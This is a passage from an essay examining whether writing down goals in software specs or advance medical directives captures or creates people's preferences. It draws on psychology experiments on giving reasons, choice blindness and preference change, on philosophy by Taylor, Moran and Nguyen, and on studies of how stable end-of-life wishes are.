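Miles and colleagues still think the effect is real, though small and inconsistent, because an effect of 0.07 remained when they kept only the studies with a low risk of bias. The screening trial also averaged over everyone who was sent the questionnaire, presumably including some people who threw it away, which would dilute any effect of answering it. So the trial is good evidence that posting questions to people does very little, but weaker evidence about people who answer them, as someone writing a directive or a spec must.

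It is also unclear how a question would change behaviour. One popular explanation is that it brings people's existing attitudes to mind, but Wood and colleagues found little support for that or for three rival explanations. The question may work only as a reminder, which Rodrigues and colleagues propose testing by comparing questionnaires with plain reminders.

Research by Pierre Chandon and others, summarised on the trade site MarketingProfs, suggests another drawback of asking people about their goals. In studies of groceries, cars and computers, the correlation between intentions and purchases was 58% higher among people surveyed about their intentions than among similar people who weren't surveyed. If the same holds for other goals, acting on a written goal is weaker evidence than it seems that the writing captured what the person wanted. Ruth may stick to her spec partly because someone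 asked her about it, even if nobody reminds her of what she wrote.

None of these studies measured people's goals directly. But if a question alone often gave people new goals, more of them would probably have changed their behaviour afterwards than did. For most entries on a form, being asked probably has much less influence than a sample answer or a ticked box.

### Giving reasons

Suppose Ruth's form asks why she wants each feature. Whoever builds the app can use her reasons to settle questions she did not foresee. But explaining her reasons could also change what she wants, since in some experiments, people who explained their preferences came to have different ones.

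The best-known experiment is in Wilson and Schooler's *Thinking too much* (1991), which compared 49 students' ratings of five strawberry jams with those of trained experts. Some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, while the others wrote about why they had chosen their university major. The second group's ratings agreed fairly well with the experts' (a correlation of .55), but the ratings of students who had analysed their reasons for liking or disliking the jams hardly agreed at all (.11). In a second study, 243 students chose university courses, and analysing reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion.

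It isn't obvious that this harmed the students, since someone who prefers a jam that experts dislike has not made a mistake. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accepted this objection in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* and designed an experiment in which students judged their own choices.

Researchers showed five posters to 43 female students. Two were paintings, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break." Half the students first wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the other half answered questions about their studies and career plans. All of them rated the posters and were then unexpectedly allowed to take one home. Of the students who had given reasons, 14 of 22 (64%) took a painting, compared with 20 of 21 (95%) in the other group.

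About three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned the students and asked whether they still had the poster, whether they had hung it up, whether they would keep it over the summer, how much they liked it and what they would sell it for. The students who had given reasons were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than the other group. Before choosing, though, they had rated the poster they took home slightly higher than the other group did.

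Wilson and his colleagues explain this by saying that some reasons are easier to put into words than others. People often don't know exactly why they like something, so when asked, they give plausible reasons that come to mind quickly. It is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is good about water lilies. The students listed about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it, although the other group showed little liking for those posters. They then seem to have adopted the opinion their reasons implied, because the reasons closely predicted their ratings (average correlation .93). At home, they no longer had those reasons in mind and went back to judging the poster as they usually would.

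Students who gave reasons and still took a painting also seemed less satisfied than those who took a painting without giving reasons. This explanation doesn't account for that, because it implies that only students who took a humorous poster as a result of the exercise should have regretted their choice. The groups are too small to support a firm conclusion, and the students' own choices determined which group they were in. Still, giving reasons may have reduced satisfaction in some other way, perhaps by making people notice faults.

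*Stranger than Fiction*, a philosophical paper about people who sincerely give false accounts of their own choices, uses the imagined example of Swati, who has picked a pair of stockings and is asked why. She takes the question as a request to justify her choice, so she looks for a justification instead of trying to work out what made her pick them, and comes to believe, wrongly, that they are the brightest pair. In a spec, an invented reason like this could do more damage than the choice itself, because it may be applied to other choices. If Ruth writes that she wants a screen because it is bright, she may get an app that is bright throughout.

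### How strong the evidence about reasons is

The jam and poster studies were small, with 49 and 43 students, and independent replications are hard to find. FORRT, which catalogues attempts to repeat published findings, has no entry for the jam study on its page for the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* and none for the poster study on its page for the *Personality and Social Psychology Bulletin*. No such catalogue is complete, so there may be attempts it doesn't list. *Learning to Decide with and without Reasoning* (Leisti and Häkkinen, 2017) cites later studies of art in which giving reasons also moved novices away from expert opinion or led to regret.

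In *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* (The MIT Press Reader), the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks raise more specific doubts about the jam study. Most students tasted all five jams before writing anything, so they may have mixed them up or forgotten what they had tasted. In an early version, five students wrote their reasons right after tasting each jam and agreed more closely with the experts, but that sample is too small to show much. The students may also have thought that the researchers would check whether their ratings matched their reasons.

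This last worry applies less to the poster study. The students knew that nobody would collect their reasons. The experimenter threw the pages into a bin in front of them, and they rated and chose the posters alone. They could also look at the posters while they wrote, so memory was hardly a problem. The poster study is therefore stronger, despite being slightly smaller.

Newell and Shanks also discuss a bolder claim, that people choose best when they are distracted and leave the decision to unconscious thought. In the original experiment, 60% of distracted people picked the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who thought about it. Many researchers could not reproduce this, and a later experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage. The work on reasons concerns what people say about their preferences, not whether they think, so these failures don't refute it, but they are a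 reason to be cautious about striking results from small studies.

Other experiments suggest that giving reasons can help. McMackin and Slovic (2000), in *When does explicit justification impair decision making?*, found that it worsened people's judgments on an intuitive task but improved them on an analytic one. In Leisti and Häkkinen's experiments, people repeatedly compared photographs that differed in things like blur and brightness, which are easy to put into words, unlike the appeal of a Monet. Explaining their choices did not make their preferences more consistent while the task was completely new, but it helped them learn, so their preferences became more stable over time.

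### Deliberation and life support

*Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support* found little sign that reflection changes choices about life support, which are much more important than choices about posters. The trial involved 199 hospital patients aged 60 or over, most of them with cancer, heart failure or severe lung disease. One group had to answer immediately, on gut feeling, while keeping a five-digit number in mind to leave less room for thought. The other group had to wait at least a minute before answering and knew they would then have to explain each decision.

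The two groups made nearly the same choices about particular treatments:

| Patients who would accept | Intuitive group | Deliberative group |
|---|---|---|
| A feeding tube | 42% | 44% |
| Antibiotics for a serious infection | 39% | 43% |
| A breathing tube | 59% | 60% |
| A tracheostomy (a longer-term breathing tube through the neck) | 37% | 41% |

Deliberation did not appear to make the choices more consistent with the patients' values either. The patients later rated conditions such as being confined to bed or needing constant care on a scale from worse than death to much better than death. Among those who rated needing constant care as no better than death, 10% of the intuitive group and 32% of the deliberative group had accepted a tracheostomy that would leave them needing it. This comparison included only 46 patients, and the difference could be due to chance.

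The one possible exception was a question about patients' general approach to care, where 45% of the deliberative group and 30% of the intuitive group wanted a low-intensity approach that focused on symptoms. A difference this large would be fairly unlikely by chance alone (P = .04), but a separate analysis found that the data fitted a real difference and no difference about equally well. The low-intensity option also came first on the list, and patients busy remembering a number may have favoured the options they heard last.

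The trial is limited evidence that reflection changes nothing. The researchers planned it to detect differences of 20 percentage points, so it could easily have missed one of 10. It is also unclear how differently the two groups thought. As a check, all patients judged whether "whales walk" follows from "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals." The groups' answers did not differ reliably. The check is hard to interpret, though, because the paper calls the conclusion logically valid but lists "no" as the correct answer.

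### Why reasons disrupt some choices and not others

The simplest difference between the poster study and the life-support trial is when people gave their reasons. The students wrote theirs before they rated anything, so the reasons could shape the rating. The patients explained each decision after making it. They knew they would be asked why, and may have rehearsed an answer during their minute of thought, but they could also choose first and defend the choice afterwards. If the timing is what matters, a form should put the question "why?" below the answer.

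The patients had also had more practice. More than half had a living will, and a similar share had talked about end-of-life care at least twice in the past year. In the poster study, giving reasons mostly affected students who had taken few art courses. Among these students, those who gave reasons rated the paintings 5.6 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for those who didn't, and rated the humorous posters 6.1, compared with 3.6. Students who had taken more courses gave much the same ratings whether or not they gave reasons. Practice may explain the difference between the studies, but the life-support trial does not confirm this, because deliberation also had no clear effect on patients without a living will or recent conversations.

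The effect probably depends most on what people are choosing between. Wilson and his colleagues say that people are unlikely to mislead themselves about a can opener, because there are few plausible reasons for liking one and they are mostly the real ones. Similarly, a patient who refuses a tracheostomy because he does not want to live in a nursing home has a reason that is easy to say and may well be what moves him. A student who likes a Monet doesn't have such a ready explanation.

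A typical spec contains both sorts of goal. Ruth can explain why she wants to see her grocery money, and nothing in these studies suggests that explaining it would mislead her. The look of the app is more like the posters. Suppose she prefers the plainer of two designs but has to explain why. She can easily say that the busier design has more charts and shows more at once, but she can't say why the plain one feels calmer. She may talk herself into the busier design and find it tiring three weeks later. For goals like this, the form should let her point to an example without giving a reason.

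Longer explanations also risk giving minor considerations more weight. *The Fewer Reasons, the More You Like It!* reports that people who explained their choices between photographs seemed to pay more attention to less important features, while people who chose silently relied more on the most important one. This can be useful when someone has overlooked something, but less so when Ruth cares a great deal about one thing and has filled in nine other fields only because the form included them.

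### Taylor on articulation

In the poster study, the students had a preference, and putting things into words seemed to distort it. The philosopher Charles Taylor describes a different situation in his essay *What Is Human Agency?* (1977), in which a person has a strong but unclear sense that something matters. He uses the term "articulation" for the attempt to say what it is.

Taylor makes two seemingly conflicting claims about articulations. The first is that they partly shape what they describe. His example is a man struggling with overeating who at first sees the struggle as a matter of dignity and his lack of control as degrading. Then someone persuades him that it is only a question of quantity, of giving up some pleasure now to have more later. The food and the cravings are the same, but the new description has changed the struggle itself, because when he gives in he no longer feels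 ashamed, only that he has given up more pleasure than he gained.

Taylor also claims that an articulation can still be wrong. The man cannot turn his struggle into anything he likes by renaming it. He may have accepted the talk of quantities because it was more comfortable, while his shame still shows when he avoids friends or lies about what he eats. In that case the description was unfaithful to him, even though it affected how he felt. Taylor thinks this is why we sometimes accuse people of deluding themselves about what they want, and not just of getting a fact wrong.

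If both claims are right, a written goal can be new without being arbitrary. Before Ruth filled in the form, she had no rule about small purchases for it to record, but she did have a feeling about fairness in her marriage that some possible rules would conflict with. Completion requires both conditions, and a theory on which people either have a preference or lack one can't explain it.

Taylor offers no independent way to check an articulation. A person can only look again, as openly as possible, at the same unclear sense of what matters, and will use words in doing so. His account also covers only some goals. He contrasts questions about what kind of person to be with ordinary choices, such as where to go on holiday, which people make by weighing up what they would enjoy more. Whether to die at home surrounded by family is a question of the first kind, but whether to save 9% or 10% is an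 ordinary choice unless Ruth has come to see saving as a matter of self-respect.

### Moran on making up one's mind

Richard Moran, in *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), starts from the observation that people normally answer questions about their own beliefs and intentions by thinking about the matter in question, not by examining their minds. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes it will rain, she thinks about the weather. If someone asks whether she intends to let her husband see her purchases, she normally considers whether to let him. When she says "I intend to keep them private" on that basis, she is making up her mind, not reporting an intention she found there. Moran calls this kind of statement an avowal.

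He contrasts it with learning about oneself from evidence, as an outsider would. A patient in therapy may accept that she resents her brother because the therapist makes a convincing case, but find no resentment when she thinks about him and what he did. She can attribute the feeling to herself but cannot avow it. Ruth would be in this position if an AI model went through her bank records and told her that she evidently values convenience over saving. She might agree that the records show this and still not adopt it as a goal.

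On Moran's account, an intention that Ruth forms in answer to the question is as much hers as one she formed last year. Her rule about purchases is therefore her own even if it did not exist before she wrote it down. Developers who say that drafting a spec clarified their aims may be describing intentions they formed while writing. But if Ruth leaves a default in place just to get to the next page, she forms no intention, and the spec contains a sentence in her name that does not express a decision she made.

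Moran's account may also explain why giving reasons can mislead people about which jams they like. People decide what to do by weighing reasons, so thinking about the reasons is the right way for them to find out what they intend. But people do not decide whether they like a taste. A student who concludes from a list of good and bad features that she must like a jam is treating her liking as something she can decide by weighing reasons.

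Completion takes more than avowal, because the answer must also fit what already mattered to the person. The students who took home a cat poster had thought of reasons and sincerely made up their own minds, but they seem to have been less happy with their choice a few weeks later. Moran can say that they decided, but explaining what went wrong takes something like Taylor's idea of faithfulness. A faithful description isn't enough either, because the person has to make the decision herself. Ruth's husband could describe her values faithfully without her having decided anything.

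### Drawing the line between completion and manufacture

These accounts explain how completion is possible, but they don't show whether a particular goal is an example of it. Ruth's rule about purchases is a hard case. It passes both tests, because she decided on it herself and it fits her wish to keep the family's money safe. But the opposite rule would pass them too, and she might have written that one if the form had mentioned unrecognised payments.

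To count as completing someone's goal, a written answer must do more than fit what they care about, since people care about many things and more than one answer may fit. It should also stay the same under an equally reasonable procedure. But if every sensible-looking form counts as reasonable, almost no detailed goal will pass this test, and writing will almost never complete a goal in practice, even if it could in theory.

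The solution is to be stricter about which procedures count as equally reasonable. A form that leaves out something Ruth would regard as decisive is worse than one that includes it. The fair test of her rule is therefore whether she would keep it after considering both privacy and fraud, in either order, rather than whether she would have written it on a form about fraud alone. If she would keep it, the rule is completion, even though a more one-sided form could have led her to the wrong rule. If her answer still depends on the order, her values don't settle the matter, and her rule was determined by the form.

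This standard seems to recommend showing people every consideration that might matter, but in practice a complete list can obscure the one or two things a person cares about. In Wilson and Schooler's study of university courses, students who had to evaluate every attribute of every course distinguished less between the courses, and their choices moved away from expert opinion. Someone therefore has to choose which considerations to show. Ruth can say afterwards whether the choice was fair, but her verdict is also an answer to a question, and the question may influence it.

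The line can still be applied to parts of a goal, though not to whole sentences. "Save 10% of income" contains a decision to save, a rough idea of how much, and a number. On any form that let her think about her family's future, Ruth might decide to save, and her other commitments might rule out 40%. Within the range that remains, she chose 10% because of the sample answer. A doctor could divide up a directive in the same way. A patient may wish not to be kept alive without any awareness of her family, however she is asked, but the number in her instruction to stop treatment after 14 days may come from the template.

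## What a written goal does once it exists

Ruth's preferences can keep changing after she closes the form, but the text stays as she left it. She may forget why she wrote a line, defend it to her husband, or see it every morning as a target in the app. Other people may act on it without knowing how sure she was. Few researchers have studied these effects with specs or directives, so much of the evidence comes from experiments on job offers, toasters and political opinions.

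### Preferences that fade after a decision

People's preferences shift while they are deciding, and the shift may not last. In *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2007) had 28 students rate features of jobs, such as working in a cubicle, on a scale from −5 to +5. The students then imagined getting two job offers. One had a short commute and a private office but lower pay and little holiday, and the other had the opposite. When they rated the features again after choosing, they liked the good points of the job they picked more and minded its bad points less, and did the reverse for the job they turned down.

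A week later, the students learned that both companies had moved out of state, and they rated the features again. On average, the ratings had returned to about their starting levels. In a second experiment, 82 students chose between two pairs of jobs, and in three of the four groups of choosers the ratings returned within 15 minutes. The exception was the group that had picked the better-paid job with the longer commute. Simon and colleagues have no clear explanation for this.

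The shift had not fully faded after a week. The students had also rated how much weight they gave to pay, holiday, commute and office, from 0 to 8. The weight they gave to their chosen job's weak points fell from 5.7 to 4.6 when they decided, and was still 4.8 a week later. The choice was hypothetical, and the wording may have exaggerated the shift, because the questions named the company only at the moment of choice.

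Each student's second booklet still contains the inflated ratings, so anyone who read only that booklet would misjudge how the student felt about cubicles a week later. A spec or directive could mislead readers in the same way. People usually write one at the moment they decide, so it may preserve a state of mind that would otherwise have faded. This is an inference, since Simon and colleagues did not study documents that anyone went on to use.

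If the inference is right, what people write would mostly be wrong about how strongly they want things, not about which things they want. The students' choices generally fitted their first ratings, and deciding exaggerated the preference they already had. For example, Ruth may write that her husband must *never* see her small purchases, but feel by the following week that she would just rather he didn't. Her first few lines could also bias the rest. Lee and Holyoak (2024) describe earlier work in which people who were still deciding judged new information in a way that unduly favoured whichever option was ahead.

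A document might also stop a preference from fading, if the writer keeps going back to it. Simon and colleagues expect their result to hold mainly for decisions that people stop thinking about, and not for someone who reconsiders their choice of car every time they buy petrol. If so, a preference would be more likely to fade for a patient who files a directive in a drawer than for Ruth, who opens her app every day.

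### Standing by what one has written

Writing something down can make people stick to it when others disagree. The classic evidence concerns judgments of line length, not goals. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, Deutsch and Gerard (1955) asked 101 students which of three lines matched a fourth. The answer was easy to see, but on two thirds of the trials all the other participants appeared to give the same wrong answer. These answers were faked, either by accomplices or with lights on a panel. Some students wrote down their own answer before learning the others' answers.

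The table shows how many times out of 24 the average student went along with the wrong answer. In the anonymous version, students sat behind partitions and pressed buttons.

| Before learning the others' answers | Anonymous | Face to face |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote nothing | 5.92 | 7.08 |
| Wrote on a pad and erased it after each trial | 3.90 | – |
| Wrote on an unsigned sheet, later thrown away | 1.37 | 1.67 |
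| Wrote on a signed sheet for the experimenter | 1.38 | 2.52 |

Even writing that students were about to erase had an effect. Deutsch and Gerard suggest that it kept students from misremembering their first impression after seeing everyone else's answers. Writing in ink on paper had a much larger effect, perhaps because the students felt that someone might see it, although they knew nobody would collect the unsigned sheets. Adding a signature made no further difference. The groups had only 11 to 13 students each, so the smaller differences in the table mean little, but the gap between writing on paper and writing nothing is large.

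In this experiment, sticking to the written answer was almost always right, because the lines had a correct match and the other people were wrong on every trial that counted. So the experiment can't show whether writing makes people resist only bad pressure or any disagreement. If Ruth writes her rule about small purchases before she talks to her husband, she may hold on to it when he nags her, which could be good, but also when he points out that neither of them would notice a stolen card.

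People who hold advance directives tend to have more stable wishes about treatment. One possible reason is that writing a directive commits them to those wishes, but people with settled wishes may also be more likely to write one.

### Choosing and then liking

Choosing something may also make a person like it more. In *Postdecision Changes in the Desirability of Alternatives*, Brehm (1956) had 225 women at the University of Minnesota rate eight household articles, such as a toaster and a portable radio. Most of them could then choose between two of the articles as payment, and afterward they rated all eight again. When the two articles had similar first ratings, the gap between them grew by 0.8 to 0.9 points on an eight-point scale, as the chosen article's rating rose and the rejected one's fell. Students who received an article without choosing it did not like it more afterward.

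Brehm explained this with the theory of cognitive dissonance. Every good point of the rejected toaster conflicts with having chosen the radio. This conflict is uncomfortable, and people reduce the discomfort by changing what they think of both appliances. On this account, Ruth would become fonder of whatever she put in her spec because she put it there.

More than fifty years later, Chen and Risen (2010) argued in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* that the experiment would give this result even if nobody's preferences changed. Ratings are imprecise, and a choice provides more information about what someone liked all along. Suppose 100 students each rate the toaster half a point above the radio. In truth, 75 of them prefer the toaster by a full point, and the other 25, who rated a bit carelessly, prefer the radio by a full point. If all 100 rate again more accurately, the average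 gap is still half a point. But among the 75 who chose the toaster, the gap has grown from half a point to a full point, although none of them changed their mind.

Brehm did something very like this when he left out 48 of the 195 students who made a choice, because they had picked the article they rated lower. He noted that their ratings had, if anything, also moved towards the article they chose. That doesn't answer the objection, because a student who rates the radio lower and then picks it probably preferred it to begin with, and will tend to rate it higher next time.

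To test the argument, Chen and Risen had 80 people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made the choice before the second ranking, and their chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 places on average. The other half chose after both rankings. The prints they went on to choose and reject had already moved apart by 1.75 places, which the choice could not have caused. The difference between 2.20 and 1.75 was not statistically significant, though with 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

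Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem behind the objection is wrong as stated, though they could recover part of it. The experiment with the prints does not depend on the theorem, and researchers have since changed their methods to deal with the problem. One solution, used in *Do Decisions Shape Preference?*, is to have people choose blind, so that their existing preferences cannot guide the choice. People chose between holiday destinations this way, and their preferences still changed afterwards. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, combined 43 studies that avoided the flaw, with 2,191 participants, and found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations. They found no sign that unpublished failures explained it.

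The effect may depend on the choice being hard. *Does choice change preferences?* (Alós-Ferrer and Granic, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment with gambles for real money. One group chose eight gambles over plainly worse ones, while the other group rejected the same eight in favor of plainly better ones. Both groups then chose between each of the eight and a new gamble, with advantages on both sides. The 586 people in the analysis picked the original gambles almost equally often, on average 6.05 times out of 8 if they had chosen them before and 6.02 if they had rejected them. But the first choices were obvious and left people nothing to reconcile, so this result doesn't contradict Brehm's theory, which concerns choices that leave something to regret.

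It is less clear how long the effect lasts. In *Is Choice-Induced Preference Change Long Lasting?*, Sharot, Fleming and colleagues (2012) had people choose between holiday destinations they had rated equally. Participants rated their chosen destinations higher a few minutes later and again about three years later. Choices made by a computer had no such effect. But only nine people in each group came back for the later ratings, so the finding needs to be tested with more people.

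This seems to conflict with the quick fading that Simon and colleagues found, possibly because Simon's team asked about cubicles and commutes, while Sharot and colleagues asked about the things people had chosen. If so, when Ruth hesitates between two layouts and puts one in her spec, she might stay fond of that layout without any lasting change in how much she values simplicity. Nobody seems to have tested this directly.

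### Defending answers one never gave

In those experiments, people had at least chosen the option they came to prefer. In choice blindness research, experimenters secretly change someone's answer and see whether the person notices. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, gave people a paper survey of moral opinions and used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. The survey had 12 statements and 160 volunteers took part, according to Corbyn's *People Can Be Tricked into Reversing Their Opinions on Morality*. Most of the reversals went unnoticed, and 69% of participants missed at least one of the two. Many of them then argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said moments before.

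People who accept a false answer as their own may only be trying to save face in front of a researcher. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) checked whether the false answers affected later ones. On a tablet, 140 participants at Lund University marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements, such as that the Swedish state should take schools back from local councils. The researcher went over four answers with each participant, two of which the tablet had moved to the other side of the scale. All participants read the statements and their supposed answers aloud, and half also explained their reasons. Anyone could press a button to change an answer.

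The participants corrected 48% of the reversed answers and accepted the rest. They were most likely to correct a reversed answer when their original view was both extreme and confidently held. They answered the same questions on paper a few minutes later and again about a week later.

| Answers now on the other side of the scale from the original | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
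| Reversed, but the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Never altered | 11% | 12% |

The people who accepted a reversal were less confident to begin with, so their views might have changed anyway. A fairer comparison counts all the reversed answers, including the corrected ones, because the tablet chose at random which answers to reverse. About 26% of these were on the other side a week later, compared with 12% of the answers the tablet left alone. So the false record did change some people's stated views, although much of the effect had gone within a week. Strandberg and colleagues report that the change was gone after a week in an experiment with faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014).

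When people accepted a reversed answer, their views moved considerably further towards it if they had explained their reasons. This fits the earlier finding that students adopted the opinions about posters that their reasons implied. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who had to explain themselves also corrected slightly more of the reversals (53% against 44%), so those who accepted one may have differed between the two groups. Across all the reversed answers, explaining made no reliable difference. However, Strandberg and colleagues found the same pattern again with 232 new participants.

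These were opinions about policy, and a researcher had deliberately deceived people. But a document can differ from what its author meant without any deception, as many of the German directives did, and someone who approves a spec that an AI agent drafted may have read only part of it. If Ruth finds a line in her spec saying that the app should hide all debts, she may assume she had a reason for it and come up with one. Her explanation would sound as sincere as the one she gave for the grocery figure.

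This makes it harder to test whether someone endorses a written goal. If someone reads the text back to them and asks "is this what you want?", people will catch errors about things they feel strongly about, but probably only some other errors. It would be better to ask the original question again before showing the old answer, as Strandberg and colleagues did on paper.

### Written goals as targets

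People often write down their goals hoping it will help them succeed. In *Setting, Elaborating, and Reflecting on Personal Goals Improves Academic Performance*, Morisano, Hirsh and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned 85 struggling university students to either an intensive online programme of writing about their goals or a control task. Four months later, the goal-setting group's grades had improved significantly more than the control group's.

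In a much larger trial, *Goal Setting, Academic Reminders, and College Success* (2019), Dobronyi, Oreopoulos and Petronijevic assigned about 1,400 first-year students at a Canadian university to one of two online goal-setting exercises or a control task, and offered half of the goal-setters reminders by email or text message. The exercises had no detectable effect on grades, credits or whether students returned for a second year, although the trial was large enough to detect an improvement in performance of 7% of a standard deviation. Morisano and colleagues had recruited only students in difficulty, so the exercise might still help such students, but the larger trial found no effect in the subgroups it examined either. The larger trial deserves much more weight than Morisano and colleagues' promising result from 85 people.

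What the goal is about may matter more than writing it down. Clark, Gill and colleagues (2020), in *Using Goals to Motivate College Students*, ran two experiments with almost 4,000 students. In one, students set a goal for how well they would do in a course, which had little effect on their results. In the other, they set a goal for how many online practice exams they would complete, and they completed more of them and did better in the course. Students have more direct control over whether they sit a practice exam than over their grade. By the same logic, "move £50 to savings on payday" would probably do more for Ruth than "save 10% of income."

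All three studies measured achievement, which is weak evidence of whether writing changed what the students wanted. The students presumably wanted good grades already, so the positive results don't show that the exercise gave anyone a new goal. The null result doesn't show that goals stayed the same either, because a student who discovered through the exercise that she would rather be a carpenter, and left, would count as a failure of the programme.

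### Nguyen on value capture

In *Value Capture* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen worries that a target can work too well. People with rich and subtle values enter a setting that offers a simplified version of them, usually a number, and the simplified version takes over their reasoning. Someone who takes up exercise for their health ends up caring about the step count on a fitness tracker. A student who loves a subject comes to care about their grade average. Nguyen's "capture" is close to the opposite of capture in the sense used so far.

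Nguyen thinks people favor simple measures because they are convenient. "We saved 10%" is easier to check, compare and defend to others than "we are living sensibly." But a measure that works for everyone has to ignore what is particular to each person. People who adopt it wholesale also stop adjusting their idea of what matters as they learn from their own lives. Nguyen compares this to buying values off the rack when they ought to be tailored.

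Ruth wanted to stop worrying about money. After six months of watching her savings percentage, she might turn down a weekend with her sister because it would bring the figure to 9%, and feel pleased about it. The form supplied her target, but even one that matched her wishes perfectly when she wrote it could later crowd out her reasons for it.

Simple standards are often an improvement, which is a difficulty for this argument. Vague values are easy to bend, and Ruth may have believed for years that she was sensible with money while saving nothing. In the case of the practice exams, a crude target served the larger purpose quite well. The standard's outside origin can't be the problem either, because people get most of their values from parents, friends and religions. If Ruth now cares about the percentage and is happy with that, Nguyen needs some reason to call it a loss and not just a change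 of mind.

The argument still holds in a narrower form, in which the target harms Ruth if she can no longer notice when it conflicts with her reason for adopting it. If she remembers that she wanted to worry less, she can spend the money on her sister and lower the target for a month. Value capture is then a matter of degree, and researchers can look for it by checking whether people revise a target when it stops serving its purpose. Nguyen's examples are recognisable, but they can't show how often people fail to make that revision.

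### Requirements and ideas

A single word can also affect how strictly readers interpret a written goal. In *Requirements Fixation* (2014), Mohanani, Ralph and Shreeve gave 42 people the same list of possible software features and asked them to sketch designs. Half received the list as "requirements" and half as "ideas." Judges rated the requirements group's designs as significantly less original.

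*Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (Mohanani, Turhan and Ralph, 2021) reported a further experiment, with 34 people, that also tested requirements with priorities attached. Across the two experiments, designs based on requirements, with or without priorities, were on average less original but more practical than those based on ideas. A later study, *How Templated Requirements Specifications Inhibit Creativity in Software Engineering*, recorded 21 pairs of designers talking through their work. The designers tended to accept the given requirements and priorities without much question, and to reject newer and more innovative ideas.

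The experiments were small, and it isn't obvious that the designers did anything wrong. A requirement is something a design has to meet, so people who read the word that way were following instructions, and a practical design may be what the client needs. Calling a goal a requirement causes trouble when the writer didn't mean that the design had to meet it. Ruth would be upset to lose the grocery figure from the opening screen, but she copied the savings target from a sample and would happily trade it for a simpler app. If her spec lists both under "requirements," a developer can't tell which one she would give up.

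## Whether written medical wishes last and guide care

Doctors may read an advance directive years after the patient signed it, so it is only useful if the wishes in it last. *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill* (Murali, Poco and Malhotra, 2025) reviews 25 studies in which seriously ill people answered questions at least twice about their goals, the treatments they would accept or where they wanted to die. In 10 of the studies, at least half of the patients changed an answer. The reviewers conclude that patients and families should prepare to make decisions when the time comes, instead of relying on what the patient wrote earlier.

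### How often people change their minds

Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable if an answer changed at least once during a study. Patients answered the questions between two and seven times, depending on the study, and studies with more rounds found more change. Among the 15 better studies, each extra round was associated with about 7 percentage points more patients changing an answer (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). The length of the study made no detectable difference.

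The definition produces some of this pattern, because a patient who has changed once can never count as stable again. Suppose no patient's wish about a feeding tube ever changes, but each patient gives the opposite answer one time in ten, perhaps after a bad night or because they misread the question. If researchers ask twice, 18% of patients will seem to have changed their minds. If they ask seven times, 52% will.

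Longer studies didn't find more change than shorter ones, as they should have if people's wishes were steadily drifting. This fits the idea that people waver around a fairly constant view, but 15 very different studies can't settle the matter. Wavering can also reflect real changes in what a person wants. Murali and colleagues mention a study that measured terminally ill patients' will to live every 12 hours and found that it rose and fell with their health and emotions. Someone who wants to carry on in the morning and has had enough by evening may mean it both times. A directive records only the answer the person gave on the day they wrote it, and learning which answer was typical would take several conversations.

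In one cancer study, the same patients' answers to the same question looked less stable over more interviews. *The Stability of Treatment Preferences Among Patients With Advanced Cancer* (Jabbarian, Maciejewski and colleagues, 2019) followed 104 people whose oncologists expected them to live six months at most. A month after the first interview, 81% still had the same preference between life-prolonging and comfort care, but only 68% kept it throughout the follow-up. The changes went in both directions, so a doctor could not have allowed for them by assuming that patients want less treatment as they get sicker.

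An earlier review, *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014), was more reassuring. In 17 of its 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences were stable. Murali and colleagues object that earlier reviews drew on studies with only two assessments a short time apart. The reviews also differ in what they count. Some figures in the 2014 review are shares of people, and others are shares of answers. If patients answer ten questions each, and each answer independently has a 90% chance of staying the same, about 90% of answers will be stable but only about 35% of patients will keep all ten.

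So the two reviews conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Murali and colleagues also used the highest figure whenever a study reported several. Even so, in 15 of their 25 studies, at least half of the patients never changed their wishes. Both reviews are compatible with a majority of people holding fairly steady views about most treatments, and a large minority whose directives would have been different if written in another month.

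Most of this research is about preferences for particular treatments. Robinson, Dewhurst and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring older people's end-of-life care preferences over time*, found that over half of the measurements in 39 studies were of this kind, and they call for research on how older people construct a wider range of preferences. One of the few broader studies comes from Sweden, where few people have heard of advance directives. Eneslätt, Helgesson and Tishelman (2021), in *Same, same, but different?*, gave 52 people, mostly retired, a deck of 37 cards with statements such as "To be free of pain." They picked and ranked their ten most important cards, and could also write their own. They did this again 5.5 to 12 months later.

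The median participant chose six of the same ten cards again, whereas picking at random would have repeated fewer than three. People mostly kept the cards they had ranked highest and replaced those lower down. On the blank cards, one person's top priority changed from "To have my teddy bear with me" to being entitled to euthanasia, though the two wishes are compatible.

Eneslätt and colleagues also compared the reasons people gave in the two interviews, and thought the reasons changed less than the choice of cards. Someone might swap one card for another and explain both choices in much the same way. This conclusion rests on a close reading of 12 people's interviews, and researchers who look for similarities between two conversations can often find them. But if Eneslätt and colleagues are right, a directive that records why a patient refuses a ventilator may stay accurate for longer than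 one that records only the refusal.

### Why people with directives seem steadier

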